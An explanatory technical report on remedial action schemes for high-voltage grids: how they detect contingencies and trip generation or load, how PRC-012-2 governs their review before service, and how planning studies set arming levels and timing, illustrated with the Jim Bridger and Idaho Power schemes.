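# How remedial action schemes and special protection systems are validated before arming

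## What remedial action schemes are and how they work

A remedial action scheme (RAS) is an automatic control system on a high-voltage electricity grid. It detects a condition that engineers have identified in advance, typically the sudden loss of a line while power flows are heavy, and responds by disconnecting generators or customers or by switching parts of the network. This can happen in a fraction of a second, too fast for an operator to check the decision, so most of the checking has to be done beforehand. In North America, the standard PRC-012-2 requires an outside review before a scheme enters service, and periodic tests and new studies afterwards.

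### Why a grid must survive the loss of any one element

Grids regularly lose equipment, such as when lightning strikes a line, a transformer fails, or a generator shuts down automatically. Engineers call such a sudden loss a contingency, and they plan and run the grid so that it can lose any single element without the trouble spreading. This is called the N-1 rule because the grid must be able to run with one of its N elements missing. The rule is needed because when a line opens, its power shifts to the remaining paths before operators can respond, in proportions determined by physics.

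*Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides that argues for wider use of these schemes, gives a simple example. A large customer draws 1,000 MW over two lines, each able to carry 500 MW. If one line fails, the other has to carry twice its capacity. A third line would solve the problem, since each line would then carry 333 MW normally and 500 MW after one failed. A RAS that cuts the customer's demand by 500 MW as soon as a line fails would also solve it.

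Without either remedy, several problems can develop, and they differ mostly in speed. Thermal overload is the slowest. Too much current heats a conductor, which expands and sags until the line touches something or a relay disconnects it. WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022), from the body that oversees reliability on the western grid, gives the time available as up to several minutes.

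Angular instability develops much faster. All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and the power a plant delivers depends on how far its rotors run ahead of the others, measured as an angle. If a fault cuts off part of the plant's path to the grid, the turbines keep driving the rotors as hard as before but less power can get out, so the rotors speed up. Past a certain angle they fall out of step, and the plant has to disconnect. To prevent this, a scheme usually has to act within one second, and it may have to act within a few cycles of the alternating current (a cycle is a sixtieth of a second in North America).

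Voltage collapse can be fast or slow, and the slow form leaves several seconds for a scheme to act. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that holds up voltage. When a line is lost, the remaining lines consume more reactive power and the voltage falls. Many loads then draw more current to compensate, which lowers the voltage further.

Any of these can start a cascade, in which the first line or generator to disconnect shifts its burden to neighbours, which then disconnect too. Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues (2025) found in *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* that voltage and angle problems, rather than heat, still set many of the transfer limits on the Nordic grid, which has long distances and weak links between regions. Beyond those limits, a single fault can collapse the voltage or throw generators out of step.

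### From measurement to action

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's grid standards. Its *Remedial Action Schemes*, the text of PRC-012-2 with explanatory notes, describes a power plant that feeds a city over two lines, neither of which can carry the plant's full output alone. To follow such a scheme through its stages, suppose each line can carry 500 MW and the plant has four 200 MW units.

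Meters or relays first measure the flow on both lines. While the total stays under 500 MW, either line could carry it alone, so the scheme is not needed. Above 500 MW, losing one line would overload the other, so 500 MW is the arming level, the flow above which the scheme must be ready. In practice, this level comes from studies and may well be lower to leave a margin.

Once the flow passes that level, the scheme is armed, either manually or automatically. It does not act on the grid until it is triggered, in this case by the opening of either line. The scheme usually detects an open line through a contact inside the circuit breaker that shows whether the breaker is open or closed. But a maintenance crew may isolate a breaker and then close it, and the contact will show a closed breaker although no power can pass. Designers therefore add other evidence, such as the absence of current, and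 monitor both ends of the line. Where time is very short, they use the relay's command to open the breaker as the signal instead of waiting for the breaker to move, which saves between 17 and 80 milliseconds, according to WECC.

The logic then turns the trigger into an action. With the plant at its full 800 MW and one line left, the scheme must cut at least 300 MW. Tripping one unit would leave 600 MW, which is still too much, so the scheme trips two, leaving 400 MW. With only three units running, tripping one is enough. The logic is in effect a table with an entry for each combination of flow and lost line, and it may run on a few wired relay contacts or a programmable industrial controller. WECC's guide calls for a maximum action as well as a minimum where one applies, because too much action can also cause problems. Shedding too much load, for instance, can drive voltage too high.

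The command travels to the plant by fibre, microwave or some other channel. Noise or a lost signal on that channel must not cause a trip. When the command arrives, the breakers at the two chosen units open, and the remaining line carries 400 MW.

All of this has to happen within the time that the problem allows. A control room's energy management system already collects measurements from the whole network, but it is far too slow to run a scheme that protects against angular instability. It typically collects measurements every two to four seconds, and WECC estimates that the round trip from measurement to action takes at least four seconds. It may be fast enough for an overload that leaves ten seconds or more to act.

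The utility PacifiCorp built a similar scheme at Aeolus in Wyoming. It is designed to trip wind generation when one of the 500 kV lines from Aeolus goes out, according to WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Report*. WECC gives voltage and line loading as the reasons for the scheme, which has an adjustable arming setpoint.

### In service, armed and operating

People who work with these schemes distinguish three states. A scheme is in service when its owner has switched it on and made it available. It is armed when the next triggering event will make it act. It operates when it acts. Levitt and colleagues illustrate these states with the same 1,000 MW customer, now served by three lines. For most of the year, the customer can lose any one line without harm, and the scheme stays disarmed. In the maintenance season, with one line out for repair, the operator arms it. The scheme cuts the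 load only if a second line then fails, which will not happen in most maintenance seasons.

Arming can be automatic, with a computer comparing flows against the arming level, or an operator can do it by hand on a recommendation from software or a written procedure. The choice affects what operators can tell from a scheme's displayed status. With manual arming, NERC notes, "armed" and "in service" may be the same status. With automatic arming they are independent, since a working scheme may be unarmed because flows are low. Manual arming also creates work for operators. Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, changes the settings of its schemes about 2,000 times a year, and Malmer and colleagues report that the company now wants to automate the procedure. Some schemes are always armed because they compute fast enough to recognise a critical change whenever it occurs.

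Schemes also differ in what triggers them. An event-based scheme responds to a specific contingency, such as the opening of a named line. A condition-based scheme responds to the state of the grid, such as an overload or low voltage, and may not need to identify the cause. WECC uses a finer division, in which "response-based" schemes measure how the grid is behaving during the disturbance and adjust their action step by step. These can match their action to the severity of the disturbance, but they are usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe fault. An event-based scheme is faster because it acts before the grid has shown any response, but its action therefore depends entirely on what a simulation predicted, perhaps years earlier. Most existing schemes in the West are triggered by the loss of a line or other element, which is a large part of why studies carry so much weight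 in approving them.

### What counts as a RAS

A RAS is easily confused with ordinary protection because the two share much of their hardware. Protection isolates faulty equipment. When a short circuit occurs on a line, relays detect it and open the breakers at the ends, disconnecting the line and as little else as possible. Even if the protection works perfectly, the rest of the grid may be unable to carry the remaining flows. The RAS responds to this problem by tripping a healthy generator, often many kilometres from the fault.

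Under the NERC definition in force since April 2017, a remedial action scheme is a "scheme designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions". Those actions include, but are not limited to, changing or tripping generation, tripping load and reconfiguring the network. The schemes' purposes range from keeping the Bulk Electric System (roughly, the grid at 100 kV and above) stable, with acceptable voltages and flows, to limiting the damage from extreme events.

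Taken literally, this definition would cover a good deal of routine equipment. NERC's *Remedial Action Scheme Definition Development* (2014), the drafting team's explanation of its choices, notes that the previous definition could have covered voltage regulators and the controls that switch capacitors, which would then have required proof that no single component failure would matter. The team therefore added fourteen exclusions. One covers relays that take a single piece of equipment out of service to save it from damage. A relay that disconnects an overloaded transformer is therefore excluded, but a scheme that trips a generator elsewhere to relieve the same transformer is not. Another exclusion covers underfrequency load shedding by distributed relays, each of which disconnects local customers when the grid's frequency drops too low, because separate standards deal with it. A third covers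 automatic sequences that an operator starts, because a person has made the decision. A scheme that an operator only arms by hand does not qualify for this exclusion, since it must still detect the critical condition before it acts.

The exclusions apply to devices taken individually. Automatic reclosing, which re-energises a line after a passing fault, is exempt by itself but becomes part of a RAS if the same scheme also cuts generation to avoid an overload. A scheme that is not on the list is a RAS only if it also meets the full definition, as Henneberg and Erwin explain in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. The drafters decided against using simulation to identify schemes because it would take a lot of work and the results would depend on each company's assumptions. The list gives quicker and more uniform answers, but it sorts schemes by what they do and doesn't show how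 much harm each could cause.

The older North American name for a RAS is special protection system (SPS). NERC stopped preferring it partly because it implied a subset of "Protection Systems", which the NERC glossary defines separately. More than 40 standards still used the old name, so NERC kept it in the glossary and redefined it to mean the same as RAS. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved that change in June 2016. IEEE, the engineers' professional society, uses a broader term, system integrity protection scheme (SIPS), in its guide to designing and managing such schemes (IEEE, 2020). SIPS includes every RAS and many other schemes, such as underfrequency and undervoltage load shedding, most of which NERC excludes from RAS. This difference matters when comparing counts from different countries.

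### Dependability and security

A scheme can fail in two opposite ways, so engineers distinguish dependability from security. Dependability is the certainty that a scheme operates when it is needed, and security is the certainty that it does not operate when it is not needed. Security in this sense does not mean cybersecurity. Operating without the proper trigger is called an inadvertent operation.

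Even a single detector involves a trade-off between catching every outage and avoiding false alarms. One way to detect a lost line is to check whether its current is below a threshold. WECC advises setting that threshold above the small charging current that a line draws even when its far end is open, and below the lowest current it carries in normal service. Raising the threshold lets the detector catch every outage, but also makes it report some lightly loaded lines as lost. Lowering it prevents these false alarms, but the detector may then miss a line that is open at the far end. On short lines, the gap between the charging current and the lowest normal current can be too narrow for this method to be reliable by itself.

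Adding a second detector can reduce either missed outages or false trips, but it increases the other. Suppose a detector misses one real outage in a hundred, and the designer adds a second, independent one. If either can trigger the scheme, it fails only when both miss, which happens once in ten thousand outages, but either detector can now cause a false trip. If both must agree, false trips become very rare, but the chance of missing a real outage rises to almost two in a hundred. Voting among three devices eases this trade-off but adds more equipment to maintain.

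Sources differ on whether failing to operate or operating by mistake is worse. Malmer and colleagues cite earlier literature and the consultancy DNV for the view that failing to operate is generally worse. In its guide, WECC tells designers to emphasise security in the devices that detect and initiate. Neither preference can suit every scheme. A small scheme that fails to trip a wind farm may leave a single line overloaded, whereas a large scheme that drops generation by mistake could lower the frequency of the whole interconnection and trigger load shedding far away.

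### How many schemes exist

The last count for the whole of North America, by Henneberg and Erwin, listed 552 schemes. There were 282 in the western region, 117 in the Northeast, and between 6 and 47 in each of the other six regions. The total combined data from different years, since the western figure came from WECC's database in April 2016 and most of the others came from a 2013 report. PRC-012-2 has not led to a newer count because it requires each Reliability Coordinator, the body with the widest operating view of its region, to keep a database of the schemes in its own area but does not require a continental total.

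The number has changed since then. Levitt and colleagues describe growth in California and a decline across much of the eastern grid, where operators want simpler operations. Nordic operators differ even more. Statnett estimates that it has hundreds of schemes, while Fingrid in Finland told Malmer and colleagues that it has almost none. The Nordic figures are counts of SIPS, and each operator had to judge for itself what counted as a single scheme.

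The set of schemes changes from meeting to meeting, even within one region. WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Review Subcommittee Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists for review that July a new scheme, Lantern, the retirement of another, Standpipe, and changes to several more, including Aeolus.

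## Review and approval before a scheme enters service

Until 2021, the outside checks on a new scheme varied by region within North America. PRC-012-2 replaced them with a single procedure. The owner sends a file to the Reliability Coordinator for review, and the scheme stays out of service until the owner has resolved every problem the coordinator finds.

### How review became mandatory

NERC adopted its first standards for these schemes in 2005, but it could enforce them only with FERC's approval. In Order 693, of March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had filed, including two that required owners to keep records of their schemes and report misoperations. It neither approved nor sent back three others, which dealt with reviewing schemes, keeping a database of them and reassessing them every five years. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), also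 known as Order 837, explains that these three left the actual procedures to regional bodies, and NERC had not filed any regional procedures. FERC called such standards "fill-in-the-blank".

Henneberg and Erwin, who helped draft PRC-012-2, describe a second objection to the old standards, which gave the reviews to the regions. The regions' main job was to audit companies and enforce NERC's standards, so a region that had approved a scheme might later have to decide whether the same scheme broke the rules.

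For years, an owner had to keep evidence that someone had reviewed a scheme, but no enforceable standard set out what the review should contain. The regions kept using their own methods. NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) examined practice in the eight regions that existed at the time. According to Henneberg and Erwin, every region had its own review process and several had their own definition of a scheme. Two identical schemes on either side of a regional boundary could therefore face different reviews, and one of them might not meet its region's definition of a scheme.

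NERC formed a drafting team in early 2014, and FERC approved the team's standard in Order 837 on 20 September 2017 because it put all the duties in one continent-wide standard, gave each duty to a suitable body and set up a central review before service. MISO, which coordinates the grid across much of the central United States, commented that it expected duplicated work on schemes that cross boundaries between coordinators. Bonneville, the federal power agency in the Northwest, objected to the four months allowed for a review. Western reviews took two weeks at the time, and Bonneville wanted a limit of four weeks. FERC replied that an owner and a coordinator can agree on a different schedule, though this helps only if the coordinator is willing to move faster.

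PRC-012-2 took effect in the United States on 1 January 2021, after a three-year period for moving the work from the regions to the coordinators. Canadian provinces adopt NERC standards separately, and British Columbia's regulator, BCUC, deferred some of the standard's requirements for a time.

| Requirement | Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Owner | Sends the Attachment 1 file to the Reliability Coordinator | Before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service, or an old one retires |
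| R2 | Reliability Coordinator | Reviews the scheme against Attachment 2 and replies in writing | Within four full calendar months, or as agreed |
| R3 | Owner | Resolves every reliability issue and obtains approval | Before service or retirement |
| R4 | Planning Coordinator | Re-evaluates each scheme | At least every five full calendar years |
| R5 | Owner | Analyses each operation or failure to operate | Within 120 days, or as agreed |
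| R6 | Owner | Submits a plan to correct any deficiency | Within six full calendar months |
| R7 | Owner | Carries out the plan and reports changes to it | On the plan's own timetable |
| R8 | Owner | Tests the working of the whole scheme | At least every six full calendar years, or twelve for limited impact schemes |
| R9 | Reliability Coordinator | Updates a database of schemes | At least every twelve full calendar months |

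The first three requirements cover only new schemes, functional modifications and retirements. A scheme already running in 2021 did not have to go through them, so confidence in its design may still rest on whatever review its region once gave it. Its first evaluation by the Planning Coordinator was due by 1 January 2026, according to Coyne (2026) in *Standards Update*. That evaluation does not cover the physical equipment because, NERC explains, the Reliability Coordinator has already confirmed the equipment in the initial review and functional tests verify it afterwards. The Reliability Coordinator may never have done that review for an older, unmodified scheme, in which case the functional tests are the only one of these two checks that applies.

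### The owner's file and the coordinator's review

Attachment 1 lists what the owner must submit. For the plant with four 200 MW units and two 500 MW lines, the file would begin with a map and a single-line drawing showing which site detects an outage, which runs the logic and which trips the units. It would then give the contingencies (the loss of either line), the arming level and the action for each combination of flow and outage.

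The owner has to provide a summary of studies showing that these actions work. The summary gives the year and grid conditions studied, the contingencies simulated and the date of the work. Unless the scheme is in the limited impact class, the owner also has to describe how the grid would perform if a single faulty component made the scheme operate inadvertently or stopped it from acting when a line opened.

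The file also covers the detectors, batteries, communication channels and logic processors, and their settings. According to NERC's notes, the owner should explain how staff isolate the functions of any device that does several jobs and how they handle firmware upgrades. A modern digital relay, for example, may protect a line and also serve the scheme, so a technician who takes it out of service to work on the line protection could disable the scheme too. The owner must also report any future grid changes that will affect the scheme, because the coordinator mainly operates the present grid and may not know of plans several years ahead.

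PRC-012-2 does not set a minimum notice period for submitting the file, but NERC expects owners to send it early because a late submission would delay their own projects. Coordinators can organise reviews as they like. Henneberg and Erwin suggest that a coordinator might meet three times a year, or review urgent projects by conference call.

The coordinator works through Attachment 2, a checklist that largely mirrors the file. For the example plant, it would check that the scheme trips the units quickly enough, that 500 MW is a suitable arming level and that the logic matches each outage to the right action. It would also check whether the scheme could interfere with other schemes or ordinary protection, and whether its design allows regular testing. The coordinator can ask about anything else that affects reliability, and it decides which devices count as part of the scheme and whether the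 scheme qualifies as limited impact.

Suppose the coordinator finds that two relays meant to back each other up draw power through the same fuse, so one blown fuse would disable both. The owner could move one relay to a separately fused circuit or show that some other automatic action would protect the grid. Either side may propose a solution, but the coordinator makes the final decision. NERC sets no deadline for this exchange because it assumes both sides will want to finish it. If the owner puts the scheme into service without resolving the issue, NERC always grades the violation as severe. It grades a coordinator's late review on a scale that starts much lower.

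An owner retiring a scheme follows the same steps but submits less documentation. The owner has to show that the grid will still perform acceptably without the scheme, for instance because a new line has made it unnecessary.

### Why the Reliability Coordinator reviews schemes

An owner studies its own scheme closely but may know little about neighbouring schemes. The Reliability Coordinator has a wider view and some awareness of problems in adjoining areas, so it is best placed to notice when two individually sound schemes would interfere with each other. If a scheme crosses a boundary between coordinators' areas, each affected coordinator must review it, separately or jointly.

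NERC's other reason is that a Reliability Coordinator is less likely to have a stake in the project. The owner and the planners may have business ties or a stake in it, since companies also install schemes to save money or to get more use from existing lines. FERC counted 15 Reliability Coordinators and 71 Planning Coordinators in the United States, but noted that one organisation may hold several roles. An organisation that both plans and coordinates the grid may therefore review a scheme that its own planners wanted.

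The coordinator has a wide view of the system but may not be an expert in relays or telecommunications. NERC recommends a review panel with experience in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, and states that the standard does not require coordinators to have more information or ability than their role implies. Coordinators can ask Planning Coordinators or regional technical groups for help, but those who help have no vote on the outcome, and the coordinator remains responsible for the review.

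The database required by R9 gives others some information about each scheme. Under Attachment 3, each entry must include at least the scheme's name, its owners, the problem it addresses, what triggers it and what it does. According to NERC's notes, entries for schemes that shed load or generation should also include the maximum megawatts shed. If a scheme trips a large plant, power flows may shift in a neighboring company's area, and that company can use the entry to judge whether to study the effect. The database need not hold detailed settings or models, so the company would have to get those from the scheme's owner.

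### Which changes need a new review

An owner has to repeat the process when it makes a functional modification. NERC defines this as any of the following:

- a change to the grid conditions or contingencies that the scheme monitors
- a change to the actions it is designed to take
- a change to its hardware that goes beyond replacing a part with an equivalent
- a change to its logic that goes beyond correcting an existing error
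- the addition or removal of redundancy.

NERC illustrates the hardware rule with the CO-11, an old electromechanical relay. A programmable digital relay is an equivalent replacement if the owner uses only the functions the CO-11 had. Using the new relay to add logic makes the change a functional modification.

In another example, a plant again connects to the grid through two lines. A new load is later connected partway along one of them, creating three line sections to monitor. Losing any of these sections is likely to require a cut in generation. The scheme therefore needs more inputs and new logic to recognise each outage, and the owner has to submit the modified scheme for review.

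Changing the level at which a scheme arms or acts does not require review if nothing else in the scheme has to change. NERC gives the example of a scheme that arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. Lowering that level to 450 MW would not require review, nor would raising the trigger of a load-shedding scheme from 1,000 to 1,100 amps.

Such changes can still matter to the grid. Suppose that flow from the example plant exceeds 500 MW for 1,000 hours a year and lies between 450 and 500 MW for another 500 hours. Lowering the arming level to 450 MW would keep the scheme armed for 1,500 hours a year, increasing by half the time in which a false signal could trip the plant. A real outage at 470 MW would also trip a generating unit that the old setting would have left running. The lower level may well be the right choice if new studies show that the remaining line cannot safely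 carry 470 MW.

Raising a level carries the opposite risk, because the line may sag too far before the scheme acts if someone has misjudged the line's rating. Heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so a line produces 21% more heat at 1,100 amps than at 1,000. If the rating allows for this heat, the higher level spares customers some unnecessary disconnections.

NERC's wording does not limit the size or direction of such a change. Taken literally, it would let the owner of the example plant raise the arming level from 500 to 600 MW without a review. If one line then opened while the flow was 590 MW, the scheme would be unarmed and the other line would carry 18% more than its rating. Other rules would still forbid the overload, and FERC made clear that PRC-012-2 does not relax TPL-001, NERC's standard for how the grid must perform after various contingencies. But nobody outside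 the company would have to check the new setting in advance, and the Planning Coordinator's next evaluation could be almost five years away.

The exemption for correcting logic errors leaves a similar gap, since a correction changes what the scheme does and can introduce a new error. The coordinator will hear of the change if an evaluation, a test or an actual operation has revealed a deficiency, because the owner must then send it a corrective action plan. PRC-012-2 places no such duty on an owner that changes a level for some other reason.

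Small changes are exempt for good reasons. Statnett makes roughly 2,000 setting changes a year and could not wait four months for each. Telling the coordinator about each new arming level, without waiting for approval, would be much less work for an owner. PRC-012-2 could have required such notice, which would have let the coordinator question an arming level of 600 MW before the next outage.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

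Regional bodies can still add their own criteria. In the northeastern United States and eastern Canada, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC) sets design criteria and a review process in its Directory 7. Its members approved a revision on 23 October 2025. IESO's *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory #7* (2025), from Ontario's grid operator, lists the main changes. One is that the direct-current supply that powers a scheme's equipment, usually a battery, must now have its own independent alarm at an operations centre staffed around the clock. The revision also expands the description of how owners should monitor schemes.

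NPCC also removed its references to R5 through R8 of PRC-012-2 because they were not workable within its single review process. Those requirements presumably did not fit because they concern schemes already in service. Owners subject to PRC-012-2 still have to analyse operations, correct deficiencies and test their schemes. IESO had voted for the revision but had not assessed its effect within Ontario.

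PRC-012-2 does not appear to have been under revision in 2026. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2026-2028* (2025) lists 18 projects continuing into that year, none of which concerns this standard. The August 2026 draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) also contains no project on it. The draft postpones the ten-year reviews of seven older standards while NERC reforms its drafting process, but PRC-012-2 is not among them. Coyne, writing for the Texas regional body in late August, also shows no revision of the standard open for comment or ballot.

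The standard may nevertheless come to apply to more companies. In 2025 NERC asked FERC to approve a wider definition of "Generator Owner". FERC says the aim was to extend reliability standards to more inverter-based plants, such as wind, solar and battery plants. FERC's *Commission Information Collection Activities* lists PRC-012-2 among the standards whose reporting burden the change affects. A company that owns both such a plant and part of a scheme would then have the duties of a RAS-entity.

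### What a review of documents can miss

The main objection to this process is that the coordinator may be checking the owner's conclusions against the owner's own evidence. Under Attachment 1, the owner submits a summary of the studies, and according to NERC's notes, full copies may not be necessary. R2 does not require the coordinator to repeat any simulation or visit a substation. If the owner's model rates the example plant's lines at 500 MW when the true figure is 450 MW, the summary can be clear and consistent and still lead to the wrong arming level, and a reviewer who relies on it would probably miss the error.

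FERC's paperwork estimate allows a coordinator 16 hours of engineering time and 4 hours of record-keeping per review. That is enough to read a file and discuss it, but probably not to rebuild a complicated set of studies. The estimate is crude, though. It assumes 1,595 submissions from owners and only one review for each of the 15 coordinators, but WECC's review subcommittee had several schemes on its agenda for a single meeting in July 2025.

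Still, a reviewer can find many errors without running a simulation. A drawing would show the shared fuse, a missing input or a communication channel with no backup. The coordinator can also see conflicts with a neighbour's scheme more easily than the owner can. Henneberg and Erwin note that the owner can obtain the studies from Planning Coordinators, transmission planners or others, in which case a second organisation has already done some of the modelling. A coordinator that doubts a result can demand more information and withhold approval until it is satisfied.

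Later checks offer limited protection against a bad model. A functional test can show that a scheme arms at 500 MW as designed, but not that 500 MW was the right level. Planners must include every scheme in their TPL-001 assessments, but NERC told FERC that planners assume the schemes operate correctly. The Planning Coordinator re-examines whether a scheme solves its problem and what happens if it fails, but the first such evaluation of a new scheme may come five years after approval.

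Neither NERC's notes nor Order 837 gives figures on how often reviews find serious faults, so it is hard to judge how effective the process is. Its design suggests that it is good at catching faults in logic, redundancy and coordination, but worse at catching wrong ratings or unrealistic operating conditions. A coordinator could reduce that weakness by simulating one or two of the most severe cases with its own model of the grid. PRC-012-2 leaves this to the coordinator's judgement.

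## Studies that set arming levels and actions

The studies that an owner summarises for the Reliability Coordinator determine when a scheme arms and how much it trips. Planners choose the outages that could cause trouble and the conditions in which they might happen, then simulate each case without the scheme. If the grid exceeds a limit, they look for the smallest action that would prevent this. The controller stores the results as a table or formula.

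### Finding the smallest sufficient action

Planners test the grid against TPL-001, and according to WECC those tests typically reveal the need for a scheme. If losing a certain line causes a problem, planners can repeat the simulation at higher and higher power flows. The arming level is the highest flow at which the grid stays within its limits without the scheme acting. Above that level, planners add actions in steps, such as tripping one generator and then two, until the grid stays within its limits.

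Engineers repeat the study for each contingency. They also vary demand, the pattern of generation and reactive power reserves, since any of these can change the arming level.

WECC advises adding some action beyond the minimum, so that the scheme still does enough if one of its components fails. Frequency limits how much generation a scheme can trip. A western scheme should not drop more generation than the largest loss the interconnection plans for, unless it also sheds enough load to match the excess. To check this, planners have to track the frequency for five to ten seconds after the event, which is longer than most stability studies run.

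### Power flow and dynamic studies

A power flow study calculates the voltages and flows on the grid after it has settled into a steady state. It suits thermal overloads, which depend on how much current the remaining lines will carry over the next few minutes. Planners can also run it repeatedly at rising load to look for slow voltage collapse. However, it assumes the grid reaches a steady state, so it can't test whether the grid will do so.

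A dynamic study tests that assumption. It starts with the fault and calculates, in small time steps, how the generators' speeds and angles and the grid's voltages change. Planners need it to study angular instability and fast voltage collapse, but it requires far more computing and much more detailed models of each generator.

Hillberg, Trengereid and colleagues (2012), in *System Integrity Protection Schemes*, give an example in which power flow and dynamic studies produce different results. They used a standard test grid with three areas, one of which exported 655 MW over two lines, each rated at about 500 MW. When they removed one line in the power flow study, the grid settled with the other about 35% overloaded. In the dynamic study, they short-circuited the first line for a tenth of a second before disconnecting it, and the generators fell out of step. A planner who saw only the power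 flow result might have designed a scheme to relieve an overload, and it would probably have acted too late.

Short circuits at the exporting end of a line disturbed the grid much more than those at the far end. A contingency list for a dynamic study therefore has to include the type and location of each fault as well as the name of the line.

### A two-line example

Suppose a group of 200 MW generating units exports power over two parallel lines, and either line can carry 1,000 MW if the other is lost. The arming level is therefore 1,000 MW, and if a line is lost the scheme has to cut whatever exceeds it. With every unit at full output, the arming table looks like this:

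| Export before the outage (MW) | Smallest cut (MW) | Units to trip | Flow on the remaining line (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | None (unarmed) | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0 | None (unarmed) | 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 200 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,400 | 400 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 3 | 900 |
| 1,800 | 800 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 |

At 1,500 MW of export, the scheme trips 100 MW more than it needs to because it cannot trip half a unit. The number of units to trip also depends on how much each one is producing. If each produces only 150 MW, tripping two units when export is 1,400 MW removes 300 MW and leaves the line overloaded. The controller should store the required cut in megawatts and choose units by their measured output.

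Other studies may change the table. If losing more than 800 MW of generation at once would trigger load shedding elsewhere, the last row is unacceptable, and operators have to hold exports to 1,800 MW even with the scheme working. If a dynamic study shows that a short circuit near the plant makes the units fall out of step at any export above 850 MW, the arming level drops to 850 MW and planners have to recalculate every action.

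The table also assumes that all other lines are in service. Suppose a crew takes a line further downstream out of service, which leaves each export line able to carry only 700 MW if the other is lost. At 900 MW of export the scheme stays unarmed, although losing one export line would overload the other by 29%. At 1,400 MW it trips two units when it should trip four, which leaves an overload of 43%. If one of the two export lines is out of service and the plant has no other route to the grid, losing the second line cuts the plant off completely, but the table still shows no action at 900 MW.

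Planners need a separate table for each combination of lines and transformers already out. With 20 important lines and transformers, covering up to two outages at a time takes 211 tables: one for the intact grid, 20 for single outages and 190 for pairs.

A scheme without these extra tables needs a lot of attention from operators. *Idaho Power RAS* (Vaughn, Schloss and colleagues, 2010) describes the utility's old scheme, which took measurements only from its own substation. Whenever a related line was out for repair, staff had to adjust the scheme or switch it off, and they also had to reduce power flows drastically. The replacement detects such outages and loads a different set of coefficients. For each contingency, it calculates 32 arming levels, each linked to a set of actions, and selects the level just below the present flow. These levels form a longer version of the table above, which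 the scheme recalculates five times a second.

### The time budget

Planners also use dynamic studies to set a deadline for the action, because even the right action is useless if it comes too late. One of the best-documented schemes is at the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming, which has four 530 MW coal units and sends most of its power west over three 345 kV lines. *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) reports that for the most severe faults, the scheme must open the generator's breaker within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds, of the start of the fault.

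The line relays take 16 milliseconds of the available time to detect the fault. The budget allows no time for communication because the fault is close to the plant, where the controller is. The controller has 20 milliseconds to process the signal and close its trip contact, and the generator's breaker needs another 25 to open. The total is 61 milliseconds, or 3.7 cycles, which leaves about 22 milliseconds in reserve. In tests, the controller took less than 17 milliseconds.

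Other faults allow more time. The signal that a line in another state has been lost must travel several hundred kilometres, but studies showed that the plant can tolerate the delay. The scheme deliberately waits after a short circuit on only one of a line's three phases, because the fault can spread to the other phases before the relays clear it. If the scheme acted at once, it might trip one unit for the first fault and a second when the fault grew worse, even though tripping a single larger unit would have been enough.

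PacifiCorp studied the timing again when it added wind farms to the scheme. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, first simulated faults without the scheme to find the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before the grid becomes unstable. For a three-phase fault at the plant, this was six cycles with the plant below 50% output and four cycles with it above 90%. They then simulated the loss of two of the three western lines with the scheme in service. The grid remained stable if the coal units tripped within five cycles of the start of the fault and the more distant wind farms within eight.

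Idaho Power's controller has only 20 milliseconds to respond to contingencies that threaten voltage stability, and the utility installed equipment that responds in under 12 milliseconds. Most other contingencies cause thermal overloads, which develop more slowly.

### How the Jim Bridger scheme calculates its arming levels

The Jim Bridger controller selects its actions before a fault occurs, because a controller cannot run a stability study in 20 milliseconds. Every 200 milliseconds, it calculates up to 64 arming levels for the contingencies it covers, determines which units it would trip for each, and stores the result. When a fault occurs, it looks up the stored action.

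The controller first combines existing outages of lines, transformers and capacitors into a single "system state". It uses this state, the contingency and the season to select a set of coefficients that planners derived from their studies. The arming level is then a base value plus weighted contributions from several measured flows of real and reactive power and from the series capacitors that will remain after the line is lost. These capacitors cancel part of a line's impedance. Bypassing some of them makes the grid less stable and so lowers the arming level.

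The controller compares the arming level with the actual flow:

*G* = *K* × (*F* − *A*) − *X*

Here *G* is the generation to trip, *F* is the plant's output or the flow west, and *A* is the arming level. *K* is a coefficient from the studies and usually equals one. *X* is the generation the scheme has already tripped in the last five seconds. If the flow is 2,200 MW and the arming level for a particular fault is 1,800 MW, the scheme has to trip 400 MW, and one unit at full output is enough. Subtracting *X* matters when a second line fails moments later. The controller freezes its calculated values for five seconds after an event because power swings would distort new measurements. If the frozen values require tripping 900 MW and a 530 MW unit has already tripped, the scheme has to trip only 370 MW more.

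Fan, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization*, count more than 600 system states. They give the number of contingencies as 38 in one passage and 33 in another, so there are at least about 20,000 combinations of state and contingency, before accounting for the four seasons. The controller has room for more, since each of its eight main coefficient tables holds 256,000 values.

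PacifiCorp accepted this complexity to trip fewer generators. Planners have to assume the worst about any condition the scheme does not monitor. In the two-line example, a controller that could not detect the downstream outage would always have to use the 700 MW arming level, and at 1,400 MW of export it would trip four units when two would usually be enough. Miller and colleagues describe three generations of the Jim Bridger scheme, each of which monitored more of the grid and could therefore use higher arming levels. Faults occur on these lines about 0.8 times a week, so tripping fewer units per fault avoids many trips over time. The plant needs the scheme in any case, because without it PacifiCorp has to cut the plant's output to 1,300 MW.

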